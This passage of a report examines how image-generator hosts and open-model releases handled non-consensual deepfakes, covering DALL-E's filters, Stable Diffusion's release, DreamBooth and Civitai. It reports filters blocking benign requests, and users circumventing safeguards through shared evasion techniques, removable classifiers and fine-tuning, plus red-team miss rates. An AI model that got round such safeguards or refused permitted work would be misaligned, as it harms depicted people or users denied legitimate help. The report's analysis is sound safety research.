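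Applicants for access to DALL-E 2 had to give an e-mail address and explain why they wanted it, as Casper, Christoffersen and Yew note in *OpenAI developed DALLE-2. Then StabilityAI made an open source copycat*. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026) describes an account tied to one e-mail address, credit card and telephone number. OpenAI also did not accept virtual numbers, so people it banned could not easily return.

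According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022), users got 50 free credits in their first month and 15 in each later month, and each credit covered four pictures from one prompt. Solaiman describes limits of this kind as a popular defence that also keeps servers from overloading. They hardly hinder a patient person who wants one picture of one victim, particularly since OpenAI sold another 115 credits for $15, or about 13 cents a prompt. The limits are more of a nuisance to someone who wants thousands of fakes.

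The rules on real faces dealt with deepfakes most directly, and OpenAI changed them within months. At first it asked users not to share photorealistic pictures that included faces. In July it lifted that restriction and began rejecting uploads containing realistic faces, along with requests for the likeness of any public figure. It had previously rejected only requests for prominent politicians, according to the notice *New DALL-E content sharing policy*. The rule on uploads was crude, but it protected people no list of names could cover, because a program only had to detect a face, without knowing whose it was or whether that person had agreed.

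Filters also checked prompts and finished pictures. They enforced broad rules, and in practice they blocked more than the rules banned. Michigan Public (2022) reported a ban on pictures of ballot boxes and protests. *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* describes a user whose first prompt asked for a crucified pope as painted by Francis Bacon. OpenAI warned the user that more violations might lead to automatic suspension, but did not explain what was wrong with the request. Solaiman adds that developers who block sensitive topics can end up blocking entire identity groups. The filters that made DALL-E 2 safer also refused requests that had nothing to do with deepfakes.

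### A clean record that nobody measured

Jang (2022) reported in OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that the company had flagged less than 0.05 per cent of downloaded or publicly shared images as possible violations. Human reviewers confirmed about 30 per cent of those and closed the accounts responsible. That is fewer than one confirmed violation per 6,600 images. Users had made just over 3 million images by then, so even if they had downloaded or shared every one, reviewers would have confirmed at most about 450 violations.

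These figures cover every kind of violation and count only those that OpenAI's system detected. They also come from weeks when the company was still choosing its users, and the artists and researchers who had waited for an invitation were not the people most likely to make fake nudes of classmates.

DALL-E 2's record seems to have stayed good as the service grew. Casper and colleagues, writing later in 2022, knew of no clear case of anyone getting particularly offensive content from it. Their evidence was anecdotal and came from Reddit posts by people who had tried to make pornography, failed, and often lost their accounts. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have since produced some sexual content with DALL-E 2, but they know of no successful use of it at scale to make NCII of particular people. The two findings aren't wholly independent, because Casper and Yew worked on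 both papers.

"No known cases" is weaker evidence than a low measured rate. People made these pictures in private, and those who succeeded had good reason to keep quiet. Fake nudes posted on forums rarely name the program used to make them. OpenAI could have measured the rate by having people check a random sample of stored pictures for real victims, but outsiders could only search the places where abusers talk.

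Still, large-scale use should have shown up in those places. Within months of Stable Diffusion's release, communities had formed to make non-consensual pictures with it and swap techniques. DALL-E 2 needed no graphics card and came with free credits, so if it had worked well for this purpose, the same people would probably have recommended it to one another. The absence of such recommendations is decent evidence against widespread abuse, but only weak evidence against isolated cases in which one user targeted one victim.

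It is also unclear why there was so little abuse. DALL-E 2 was available for only about four months before anyone could download Stable Diffusion, and for most of that time few people had access. After August 2022, someone who wanted a sexual fake had little reason to try to get past OpenAI's filters. The safeguards may have blocked these people, or they may have gone straight to the easier tool. If they went to the easier tool, the clean record would partly reflect abuse moving elsewhere.

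Casper and colleagues go further and hold OpenAI partly responsible for what people did with its competitor's model. They argue that OpenAI published its method and showed that it worked, which helped Stability AI build an imitation in under five months, and that people can use a capability as freely as its least restricted version allows. They criticise OpenAI's risk document for barely discussing imitators, though it did warn that the preview "could motivate various actors to increase their investment" in related technologies, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database. Casper and colleagues concede that such generators were probably inevitable, but think that even a delay would have given regulation and safety research time to catch up.

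### Faces return

The ban on uploading faces lasted about two months. In September 2022 OpenAI told users by e-mail that they could edit pictures of real people again. Gizmodo quoted OpenAI as explaining that users missed trying outfits and hairstyles on themselves, that a reconstructive surgeon had been using DALL-E to help patients visualise results, and that filmmakers wanted to edit scenes with people in them. According to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator DALL-E Now Allows Users to Edit Human Faces* (2022), OpenAI also said that it had made its filters better at rejecting sexual, political and violent requests and had built new ways of detecting misuse.

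These are reasonable things to want from an image editor, but the change made OpenAI's filtering harder. Previously, the filters had to detect whether a picture contained a realistic face, which a program can usually do. Now they had to estimate whether an edit would harm the person in the picture, without information about who that person was or whether she had consented.

Later that month OpenAI removed the waiting list. By then people were making more than 2 million pictures a day, compared with 3 million in total during the first several weeks of the preview. OpenAI attributed the decision to what it had learned from real use and to its improved safety systems. VentureBeat's *OpenAI removes DALL-E beta waitlist, tests API* placed the decision in the context of a growing number of more accessible rivals, including Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. Both explanations may be right. If competition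 played a part, open releases affect people who never download them, because they make it harder for hosts to be strict.

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI put DALL-E 3 into ChatGPT, which wrote the prompts for the image model. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, ChatGPT could refuse to write a prompt. Further classifiers and blocklists checked the prompts it did write, and the system removed the names of public figures. This worked well on the names people were most likely to test. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's first election test, ChatGPT Plus got a perfect score on Trump and Biden.

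OpenAI estimated that ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Biden, Kamala Harris, JD Vance and Tim Walz in the month before the 2024 presidential election. That is about 8,000 a day, which suggests considerable demand. But the number of refusals is not the number of deepfakes prevented, because one person could be refused several times by rewording a request, many people probably wanted a cartoon or a birthday card, and some of those who wanted a fake will have made it with another tool.

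### Taylor Swift, January 2024

In late January 2024, sexually explicit AI-generated pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, some of them violent, spread across the message board 4chan and the social network X. People reportedly viewed one post more than 47 million times before it came down. The pictures appear to have come from Microsoft Designer, a hosted, filtered generator that ran on OpenAI's DALL-E 3.

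Graphika, a firm that researches disinformation, traced the Swift pictures to a community on 4chan, where making such images had become a daily challenge. Members of a Telegram group had also been discussing how to get around the safeguards in Designer and Microsoft's Bing Image Creator to make pornographic pictures of celebrities. These users learned from one another how to beat the filters, which puts a company that screens requests one account at a time at a disadvantage.

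The evidence linking the pictures to Microsoft's tool is strong but indirect. It consists of what group members wrote and Microsoft's response, rather than published records matching a picture to an account. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called the pictures "alarming and terrible", and the company changed Designer to prevent more of them.

X had much more trouble stopping the pictures from spreading. It had a policy against manipulated media and said it would suspend accounts that had helped to spread them, but other accounts kept reposting them. On 27 January it blocked searches for Swift's name, and it restored them two days later. Her fans flooded the relevant hashtags with concert footage and promoted a slogan calling for her protection. Before the end of the month, four US senators, Dick Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Amy Klobuchar and Josh Hawley, introduced a bill that would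 let victims sue people who made or held such forgeries with intent to distribute them.

Few victims could expect help on that scale. Swift's name is also among the easiest for a company to put on a blocklist, so the case is a poor guide to how well the same filters protected women unknown to anyone at Microsoft. A small batch of pictures from a screened generator reached tens of millions of views because another company could not contain them, so the number of deepfakes users make is not enough to judge a service by.

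Microsoft could at least fix its own product, because a change to a filter on a host's servers applies to every user at once, including those who already know how to get around the old filter. The host can also search its logs for other people who used the same wording, close their accounts, and add the wording to its tests to check that later updates still block it. A company that has published its model's weights can only release a safer version, and users can keep running the old one.

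A company that hosts a model can withdraw it completely. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2* page for developers now lists the model as "Shut down", so nobody can exploit any weaknesses it had. People can still run the first Stable Diffusion, which is the same age. But neither companies that host models nor those that release them openly can recall pictures that users have saved, and the Telegram group could still look for another weakness or another generator after Microsoft's repair.

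### Public figures, unless they object

In March 2025 OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with the image generator built into GPT-4o and relaxed its policy to allow images of adult public figures unless they had opted out. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, found the new rules much more permissive than those for DALL-E. He uploaded a selfie and asked ChatGPT to add a bear in the background. The resulting image got some details wrong, but he wrote that the man in it was "very clearly me". Under its July 2022 rules, OpenAI would have rejected the upload.

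Joanne Jang, who was DALL-E's product manager in 2022 and led OpenAI's work on model behavior by 2025, gave the reasons in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She wanted to replace blanket refusals in sensitive areas with rules aimed at preventing real harm. She argued that staff at AI companies should not decide what other people may create, and that they tend to focus on worst cases and overlook the small pleasures and useful pictures that a ban prevents. The old approach had also led the model to refuse requests to make someone in a picture look heavier, as though that were offensive in itself. Jang did not want OpenAI to decide which public figures were important enough to protect, so the company created an opt-out list, which she described as open to anyone the model could depict. OpenAI kept stricter rules for people under 18.

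Her point about overlooked benefits is fair, but a permissive rule often harms people other than those it benefits. A user can enjoy a joke image of someone who may have had no say in it. An opt-out leaves the work to the person depicted, who has to know that the tool exists, suspect that somebody will misuse it, and find out how to object.

BGR complained that OpenAI had not explained how to opt out and objected to how easily ChatGPT could now make deepfakes. The University of Technology Sydney observed in April that fakes of public figures were already plentiful, and that Australian politicians had either decided against opting out or did not know they could (UTS, 2025). A reader of Jang's post asked about opt-outs for "normal" figures. An opt-out list would not help private people much, because the model does not know their faces until someone uploads them. To honour a private person's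 objection, OpenAI would have to keep a record of her face and compare every upload with it.

### Sora and the question of who has to act

For Sora, the video app it launched later in 2025, OpenAI switched to an opt-in system. Users could record their own face and voice and decide who else could put them in a video. Anyone who had not opted in was supposed to be off limits. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* names non-consensual use of people's likenesses among the new risks and lists further precautions. OpenAI began with a limited number of invitations, restricted all video uploads and any pictures that showed a realistic person, and applied stringent moderation to anything involving minors.

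This was close to the DALL-E 2 rules of July 2022, with an exception for people who had agreed. It blocked the simplest way to make a deepfake of a private person, which is to upload her photograph. A former partner who wanted to animate a holiday picture of her would have to get past a check that only had to recognise a realistic person.

The rules were weaker for people the model could already depict. Some videos of celebrities who had not consented evidently got through, since the study of Sora users mentioned earlier found people objecting to them. Sora also had a public feed, the closest OpenAI came to Midjourney's arrangement, but viewers shared ways to evade the rules as well as expressing disapproval. Any protection Sora gave private people probably came from the restriction on uploads, which took effect before a video was made.

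In July 2026, Meta tried the opposite default with its new Muse Image model, which let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported that Meta did not notify the people depicted and that anyone who objected had to opt out. Meta pointed to protections built into the tool. The campaign group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. Meta removed it after a public outcry, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed*.

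Meta hosted its generator and had all the control over it that OpenAI had over Sora. It used that control to make pictures of strangers easier to generate. Hosting also let Meta withdraw the feature soon after the complaints, which it could not have done with a downloadable model. But the complaints came from Instagram users who had heard about the feature, and Meta might not have responded to less visible harms affecting fewer people.

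### What still gets through

OpenAI has published more about its filters' failures as its models have improved. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) acknowledges that, without safeguards, the model's greater realism could allow more convincing deepfakes. To test its safeguards, the company wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden pictures of all kinds, let the model generate them, and checked which ones its filters would have caught. It tested both the standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons about a request before drawing.

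| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the prompt filter | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Of these, caught by the image filter | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Of these, caught by at least one filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed by both filters | 27 | 58 |
| Missed pictures as a share of all generated | 0.87% | 0.84% |

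The percentages in the bottom row are calculated from OpenAI's counts. In standard mode, the image filter caught more than the prompt filter, but the prompt filter stopped 60 forbidden pictures that the image filter would have let through. The final result in thinking mode was almost the same. OpenAI had trained this mode to turn forbidden requests into harmless pictures, so it produced far fewer forbidden pictures, but those that remained were harder for the filters to catch.

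A failure rate below 1 per cent on deliberately difficult prompts is impressive, but at OpenAI's scale it could still let through many forbidden pictures. If one in every 100,000 of the 3 billion pictures people make each week began with a request as hostile as these, there would be 30,000 attempts a week, and about 260 forbidden pictures would get through at the standard mode's rate. The one in 100,000 is invented for illustration. OpenAI could estimate the true figure from its logs, and that figure would be more informative about deepfakes than any test with prepared prompts.

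The test also depends on what OpenAI forbids. An automated grader decided which pictures broke the company's rules, so a picture that the rules allow counts as safe, however misleading it might be. This may help explain why results for political images differ so much. In OpenAI's tests of the next model, Images 2.5, 0.35 per cent of political prompts led to a forbidden picture. But NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images d'OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox*, published in October 2026, reports that OpenAI's new generator produced images conveying false claims about candidates in the US midterm elections in 80 per cent of cases. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, was checking for falsehoods rather than breaches of OpenAI's rules.

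The 80 per cent figure isn't directly comparable with ChatGPT's perfect score on candidates in early 2024, because the two groups of testers used different prompts and standards. But the difference is in the direction one would expect after OpenAI ended its blanket refusal to depict public figures. Although its filters had become more sophisticated, the more permissive policy they enforced seems to have mattered more for political deepfakes.

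People can also deliberately bypass the filters, and in October 2026 researchers were still doing so on the leading hosted image generators. Under OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, anyone who circumvents the company's safeguards may lose access, but OpenAI can enforce this only against users it detects.

In December 2026, NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d'images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* reported that ChatGPT readily made fake front pages of real newspapers, with false stories about European leaders. Earlier generators could rarely render text accurately enough to do this. The photograph on such a page may be harmless, since the false claim can be in the headline.

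## Stable Diffusion: from a supervised test to downloadable weights

In early August 2022, most people who used Stability AI's Stable Diffusion did so by asking a bot on a moderated Discord server, much as people used Midjourney. From 22 August, anyone could download the model for free. The public version was the one researchers had received earlier that month, with a little extra training. Comparing Stable Diffusion before and after its release is therefore cleaner than comparing Midjourney with DALL-E, where any difference in the pictures could come from a difference between the models.

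### The test on Discord

Stability AI admitted testers in waves, according to The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* (2022). Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* reported more than 10,000 testers creating 1.7 million images a day, or about 170 each. Testers typed prompts into channels on a server, and a bot replied there with pictures. *DiffusionDB* contains 14 million pictures from those channels, roughly eight days' output at that rate.

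The server had strict rules against illegal, hateful, sexual and violent pictures, and against sharing prompts that contained personal information. A filter blurred pictures it flagged as unsuitable, and moderators could remove any it missed. Stability AI therefore had nearly all of Midjourney's moderation powers.

Some sexual pictures still got through, but nobody knows how many. *DiffusionDB* ran a detector over the collection and checked a sample by hand. Fewer than a third of the pictures the detector flagged were unsuitable, and it missed an estimated 70 per cent of those that were. The paper's map of the prompts, which is more informative about deepfakes, shows two groups of requests for photographs, one for objects and the other for celebrities. Testers evidently didn't mind other people seeing them ask for famous faces, and the rules described above don't forbid a fully clothed fake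 of a film star.

Kamachee and colleagues found no report that the test included deliberate attempts to make NCII, which is an obvious gap in a safety trial. Ordinary use could not fill that gap, because the rules banned sexual pictures. The company was learning how people behaved on a supervised server, but it was about to let them use the model unsupervised.

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder and chief executive, relied on several thousand developers and supporters for advice on when the release would be safe, which they discussed on Discord, according to the Taipei Times (2022). This gave them more influence than Midjourney's members had over its rules. But they wanted the model, and most of the people who might appear in its pictures were not in the discussion to object.

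### A form for researchers, and a leak

On 10 August Stability AI announced that researchers could have the weights. ActuIA puts the number of researchers at about 1,000. They applied through Hugging Face, and Casper, Christoffersen and Yew describe a form on which applicants gave an e-mail address and a reason for wanting the model.

Within days the weights were on 4chan, where users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 314* dates this to 17 August. Mostaque called the leak "unfortunate" in a TechCrunch article that Mind Matters (2022) quotes.

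For about five days, people were using versions of the same model both on the moderated server and through the leak. The server prohibited sexual pictures, which a filter blurred and moderators removed, while people on 4chan had come for them. The two groups were not alike, and 4chan's users might have behaved badly on the server too. But the leak showed that the model could already make sexual fakes of celebrities during the test, so any shortage of them on the server came from the controls and the testers' own restraint.

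The leak probably added little harm, because the public release followed so soon. It would have mattered more if Stability AI had planned to release the weights only to researchers.

### Why Stability AI released it

In its launch post, the company looked forward to "democratizing image generation" by letting researchers and the public run the model on ordinary graphics cards. Mostaque defended the decision more bluntly in remarks The Decoder published: "A percentage of people are simply unpleasant and weird, but that's humanity." He thought many AI enthusiasts' caution was paternalistic and showed too little trust in society. He expected the hundreds of thousands of people working with the model to develop countermeasures, and was confident that "the net benefit will be immensely positive".

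Trusting society is reasonable if one untrustworthy person can do only a little damage. But one per cent of several hundred thousand people is several thousand, and each can make fakes of as many women as he likes. The charge of paternalism also applies only when a company protects its users from their own choices, which is not what a woman who objects to a fake nude of herself is asking for.

Mostaque also argued that people had to get used to these models "because they're coming one way or another", as quoted by the technology writer Andy Baio in *Opening the Pandora's Box of AI Art* (2022). The Taipei Times agreed that someone else would have released such a tool if Stability AI had not. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the first widely used open model had to be good at generating nudity, since three months later Stability AI itself released one that was bad at it.

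The hope for countermeasures has fared better, at least for inspecting the training data. About a week after the release, Baio and Simon Willison put more than 12 million of the training images into a searchable public database. In December 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford researchers had found more than 1,000 illegal images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, the open collection of image links from which Stability AI had drawn its training images. Outsiders could not examine DALL-E 2's training data this way because OpenAI never released it. But finding the illegal images did not change the copies of Stable Diffusion that people already had.

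### The licence and the removable filter

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* named two safeguards, a licence and a "Safety Classifier". The licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, permitted commercial and private use. It made ethical and legal use "your responsibility" and required anyone who shared the model, or built a service with it, to pass on the licence.

Such terms can have some effect on a company that sells a service based on the model, because the company can be traced and has something to lose. They have much less effect on someone running the model at home, whom Stability AI cannot monitor. If a victim reported a fake to Stability AI, it would have no log to identify who made it.

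People could switch off the classifier because it was a separate program that checked each picture only after the model had finished it. Removing it did not affect the model's ability to generate images.

The release post also suggests that Stability AI intended the classifier to spare users unpleasant surprises, not to protect the people in the pictures by restraining users. The post said the classifier removed "outputs that may not be desired by the model user" and noted that people could readily adjust its settings. Given that purpose, it makes sense to let users turn the filter off.

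Stability AI still offered supervised access, but on less attractive terms. It shut down the Discord bot when it published the weights, according to CDM, a site about music and technology. Former testers could pay for DreamStudio, which charged just under $12 for about 1,000 prompts and restricted sexual and violent requests. They could also run the model themselves, without restrictions or fees, if they had a graphics card with about 7 gigabytes of memory. The Discord community stayed open for discussion, and its moderators could still expel people, but expelled members could keep generating images at home.

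### Reddit's bans

Two days after the release, Reddit banned three forums devoted to sexual images made with Stable Diffusion. The notice on one of them cited Reddit's rule against non-consensual intimate media. Baio presumed the reason was a rush of fake nudes of Emma Watson, Selena Gomez and other famous women.

Reddit acted quickly, but it could remove only a place to post. In May 2023 Forbes (2023) found 14 Reddit forums for AI-generated pornography, ten of them less than two months old. One had been running since September 2022, the month after the bans, and had 54,000 members. Another had more than 60,000. The bans had failed to keep AI-generated pornography off Reddit itself, though these figures don't measure NCII, because much of this pornography shows people who do not exist.

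Other users gathered on a Discord server called Unstable Diffusion. Gupta (2022), in *Unstable Diffusion*, studied Reddit discussions about the server, but not the server itself. He found people trading advice on how to improve their pictures, avoid safety controls, and save their pictures and models in case Discord closed the server.

This community used the same chat service as Midjourney's, and its members also learned by watching and advising one another. But whether an audience restrains people, as Holz thought, depends on what the audience likes. In a group formed to make sexual pictures, a user gains standing by making better ones. Once people have the weights, members whom a host such as Midjourney would expel can set up their own community with different rules and still have everything they need to make pictures.

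### DreamBooth

Before people could fine-tune Stable Diffusion with DreamBooth, it was little use for making fakes of people who were not famous, which accidentally protected nearly all of them. Baio tried to make portraits of himself when it was released and failed, although there were many photographs of him online. Even its images of Danny DeVito were poor.

On 26 August 2022, researchers at Google announced DreamBooth but did not release the code, citing the risk that "malicious parties might try to use such images to mislead viewers". According to Baio's *Invasive Diffusion* (2022), an engineer at Amazon's cloud division published a version for Stable Diffusion 11 days later.

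That autumn Baio followed a video tutorial to train the model on 30 photographs of himself, using a rented graphics card. It took about 20 minutes and cost about 40 cents. He enjoyed the results, which showed him as a Viking and as a Greek statue, but expected people to do the same with pictures of former partners and colleagues. Models that other users had trained on pornography were already appearing, and he called combining these with training on a real person's photographs "a disturbing inevitability".

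DreamBooth changes a model's weights, so outsiders can use it on a hosted model only if the host offers it. Google withheld its own code, but this achieved very little because Google controlled neither Stable Diffusion nor the engineers who were free to experiment with it. The open release let people switch off a filter, and it also let outsiders give the model an ability that Stability AI had not given it and share the method with everyone else.

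Kamachee and colleagues cite an estimate by ActiveFence, an online-safety company, that discussion threads about making NCII of private individuals increased by 400 per cent between 2022 and 2023. The estimate covers threads rather than images, and people had other tools by then. But the increase is consistent with this account, because DreamBooth newly exposed private individuals, and we would expect more discussion of them if people were using it.

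### Three generations on Civitai

For version 2.0, released in November 2022, Stability AI again took its training pictures from LAION-5B, but first removed adult content with a filter that LAION had built. A model that has learned to draw both children and pornography can combine them. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022) reports that Mostaque presented the filtering as a choice between the two.

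Many users disliked the result, and Stability AI followed it in July 2023 with SDXL, which became popular for sexual content again. Kamachee, Casper and their co-authors compared the three generations in a December 2025 paper, revised in 2026. They searched Civitai for images tagged with each generation, using the terms "nsfw", "nude" and "naked". They also counted the models derived from each generation and uploaded to the site, separating those tagged as sexual from the rest. The bottom row of the table is based on their counts and ratios.

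| | Version 1.x | Version 2.x | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| First released | August 2022 | November 2022 | July 2023 |
| Sexual pictures in the training data | Included | Filtered | Not disclosed |
| Results for the three searches | More than 179,000 | 128 | More than 300,000 |
| Sexual models | 37,075 | 186 | 19,015 |
| Sexual models for each non-sexual one | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| Non-sexual models | About 75,700 | About 930 | About 27,600 |

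Civitai searches returned at least 1,400 times as many results for version 1.x as for version 2.x. The real gap is probably larger, because Civitai displays no more than 100,000 results per search. SDXL's total looks like the sum of three searches that each reached this limit.

But people hardly used version 2.x for anything. Civitai had about 930 non-sexual models based on it and about 75,700 based on version 1.x, or about 81 times as many. People will make few images of any kind with an unpopular model, including sexual ones.

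The ratios can be used to correct roughly for version 2.x's lower popularity. If people had made sexual models from version 2.x as readily as from version 1.x, there would have been about 460 of them alongside its 930 non-sexual models. There were 186, or about 60 per cent fewer. For search results, version 1.x had about 2.4 per non-sexual model and version 2.x had 0.14, or about one-seventeenth as many. Both comparisons are imprecise because the number of non-sexual models is a crude measure of how much people used each version, but unpopularity alone does not explain the difference.

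The correction may also remove too much, because the filter may have caused some of version 2.0's unpopularity. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said that people had abandoned it "because it can not generate any NSFW content". If many users left for that reason, the filter also caused part of the 81-fold gap in ordinary use.

Other changes also drove people away from version 2.0. It was worse at drawing celebrities and imitating artists, which Meyer attributes to a new way of encoding prompts rather than to the cleaned data. If the encoding connects a name only weakly with a face, the model will draw the wrong person. Users who wanted a particular painter's style had a reason unrelated to nudity to avoid version 2.0, and the comparison cannot separate them from users who avoided it because it was worse at nudity.

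Sexual use returned with SDXL, but this doesn't settle whether the training data caused it, because Stability AI's technical report on SDXL included no details about sexual pictures in that data. Kamachee and his co-authors write that the company "appears to have reverted" to training on such pictures, citing the rise in sexual use. Since they use the rise to infer what was in the training data, it can't also be independent evidence that the data caused the rise. The researchers acknowledge that changes in the models' design or in users' preferences may have contributed.

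A search for "nude" also returns invented women and cartoons, not only fakes of real people. The researchers used sexual content in general as a stand-in for NCII, partly because looking for NCII itself would have raised legal and ethical problems. They checked the video models they studied and concluded that these were not used mainly for cartoon pornography, but they report no such check for the three generations of image models. For celebrities, the stand-in may even understate the difference, because a fake nude of an actress requires both nudity and a famous face, and version 2.0 was bad at generating either.

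Stability AI released two open models three months apart, but people used them very differently. Once the models were downloaded, the company's choice of training data affected how they were used far more than the licence or the removable filter did.

### How much filtering can achieve

The comparison does not show that version 2.0 reduced the total number of sexual deepfakes. People who wanted to make them could keep using version 1.x, which was already on their computers. They seem to have ignored version 2.0 because filtering made it less useful to them.

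Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new open models are still useful even when an unsafe model already exists. They call the opposing view the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Many of those who make NCII are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if the easiest tool blocks their requests. They compare this with online piracy, where one analysis found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 per cent, although determined people could still find it.

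The reply is persuasive about casual users, but it applies poorly to version 2.0 because people already had the older, riskier tool, along with tutorials and add-ons made for it. Stability AI would probably have done much more good by filtering version 1.0, when there was no comparable open model to go back to.

Even a filtered first release would not have stayed safe. People can teach a filtered model to draw nudity by fine-tuning it on sexual pictures, and the 186 sexual models based on version 2.x suggest that some did. Fine-tuning takes pictures, computing power and some skill, but only one person has to do it, because everyone else can download the result. How well filtering works therefore depends partly on whether the sites that distribute models host these fine-tuned versions.

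Developers can try to make such retraining harder. Kamachee and his co-authors describe a 2025 method that helped a diffusion model resist up to 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on sexual pictures, though it could still learn from harmless ones. Most existing methods of removing an ability from a finished model are more fragile, and clever prompts or a little further training can partly undo them. Filtering the training data can also be too weak to make a difference. Alibaba reported filtering the data for its open video model Wan 2.1, but the model still became popular for sexual videos.

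### What Stability AI could take back

Stability AI switched off its Discord bot in a day, but it could not switch off version 1.x. It also could not rely on later, safer versions. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that advises families about media, points out in its review *Stable Diffusion* that users can remove the protections in those versions too.

A fine-tuned model is just as hard to withdraw. In the autumn of 2022 Ogbogu Kalu, a student in Canada, used DreamBooth to train Stable Diffusion on 32 pictures by the illustrator Hollie Mengert, and published the result under her name without asking her. He learned from Baio that she found this invasive, and within two minutes of replying he had renamed the model and added a note that she was not involved. He did not take it down, and doing so would not have removed the copies people had already downloaded. Someone who trains a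 model on a former partner's photographs is less likely than Kalu to listen to the subject's objections.

The Stanford researchers reported illegal pictures in LAION's training data, and eight months later, in August 2024, LAION released a cleaned version. Models already trained on the old version are unchanged, and Kamachee and colleagues note that people still commonly use them.

Stability AI returned to Discord in 2024 with Stable Artisan, a paid bot with plans starting at $9. Christian Laforte, then the company's co-chief executive, told VentureBeat that the first version would give it a chance to "monitor user behavior" before it added features. Users had to accept terms of service and be at least 13 (Stability AI, 2024). The company had rebuilt much of the arrangement it gave up in August 2022, but only for customers who chose to pay, and the older models remained free.

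Stability AI's licences meanwhile became more focused on money. The company admitted that its terms for Stable Diffusion 3 had caused "some confusion and concern". Digital Trends' *Stable Diffusion just got better and cheaper* describes the revision, which removed limits on the number of images and limited the enterprise licence requirement to businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue. A licence is better suited to collecting fees from businesses of that size than to preventing deepfakes, because such businesses are easy to find.

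By 2026 the Stable Diffusion family was used in two largely separate settings. Stability AI sells hosted products under its *Terms of Service* (2025), which include an acceptable use policy and apply to its website, Discord bot and programming interface. In Kamachee and his co-authors' comparison, versions 1.x and SDXL still dominated the searches for sexual images on Civitai, at least three years after Stability AI released version 1.x.

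## Civitai: a moderated community for sharing open models

Civitai, the site Kamachee and colleagues searched for sexual images, lets people publish image models and LoRAs along with sample pictures. It opened in November 2022, three months after Stable Diffusion became downloadable, and two years later it had about 3 million registered users and at least 12 million visitors a month. Members comment on and like one another's work and tip its creators. The company sets rules, grades displayed pictures using automatic classifiers and manual review, and takes requests from people who want their likeness removed.

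Midjourney offers much the same, except that its members download images, while Civitai's can download the models and run them on their own computers. Civitai's history is therefore a fair, though imperfect, test of what a moderated community can do without controlling how people use its models. It is imperfect because Civitai's members may have wanted different things from Midjourney's from the start.

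### Models of real people

Hawkins and colleagues used Civitai's programming interface to list every model that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". Almost all of these were meant to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, and most had the person's name in the title. By the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models with this tag, four in five of them LoRAs, and people had downloaded them 14,908,183 times.

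Wagner and Cetinic (2025), in *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI*, found nearly the same number using a different method. They counted the add-on files that carried Civitai's own "person of interest" flag and found 33,804, about 15 per cent of all add-on files on the site. The two counts must largely cover the same files, but because they agree, careless tagging is unlikely to explain the total.

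Uploaders used the "celebrity" tag loosely. More than 1,000 of the models also had an Instagram tag, and one of the women depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 depicted women, one a man and two mixed groups. Hawkins and colleagues then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, a much larger general-purpose repository, and judged 2,081 to be deepfake models, about 96 per cent of which targeted women.

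Only 2,804 people had uploaded the celebrity models, and one of them had uploaded 975. About half had uploaded a single model each, so the other roughly 1,400 people supplied 96 per cent of the collection. A company could review that many accounts by hand, so the site's size does not explain why the models stayed up.

The 14.9 million downloads don't measure how many deepfakes people made, because someone may download a LoRA and never use it, or use it to make thousands of pictures. Some of those pictures will be harmless fan art, and the researchers deliberately generated none themselves. The tags give some idea of what people wanted. Uploaders tagged 4,998 of the models "sexy" and 2,975 "pornstar", but only 77 "nude". Civitai banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had good reason to avoid the plainer words.

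Public counts also miss models that people keep private. Civitai's own figures, which Kamachee and colleagues cite, show that users trained 446,000 LoRAs with the site in 2024. That is about twice the number of add-ons of all kinds that Wagner and Cetinic found published there in January 2025. Some of the unpublished files were surely failed attempts, but others may depict people whom their creators did not want to name publicly.

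Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Civitai had not loosened its rules on deepfake models that summer. Hawkins and colleagues attribute the rise to Flux's better pictures and the ease of training LoRAs for it. The timing alone would be weak evidence, but the types of model people made for Flux also support this explanation. In December, 44.3 per cent of the Flux LoRAs uploaded to Civitai were deepfake models.

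### Civitai and Hugging Face compared

At first, Civitai and Hugging Face seem to differ in how strictly they moderate. Hawkins and colleagues searched both sites for models with Stable Diffusion or Flux in the name, dropped the rarely used ones, and labelled the rest by hand. They counted a model as "sexual" if its title advertised sexual content or if it depicted a performer in pornography.

| | Civitai | Hugging Face |
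|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion models examined | 7,119 | 3,872 |
| Of these, deepfake models | 799 (11%) | 11 (0.28%) |
| Of these, sexual models | 233 (3.3%) | 178 (4.6%) |
| Flux models examined | 3,072 | 1,286 |
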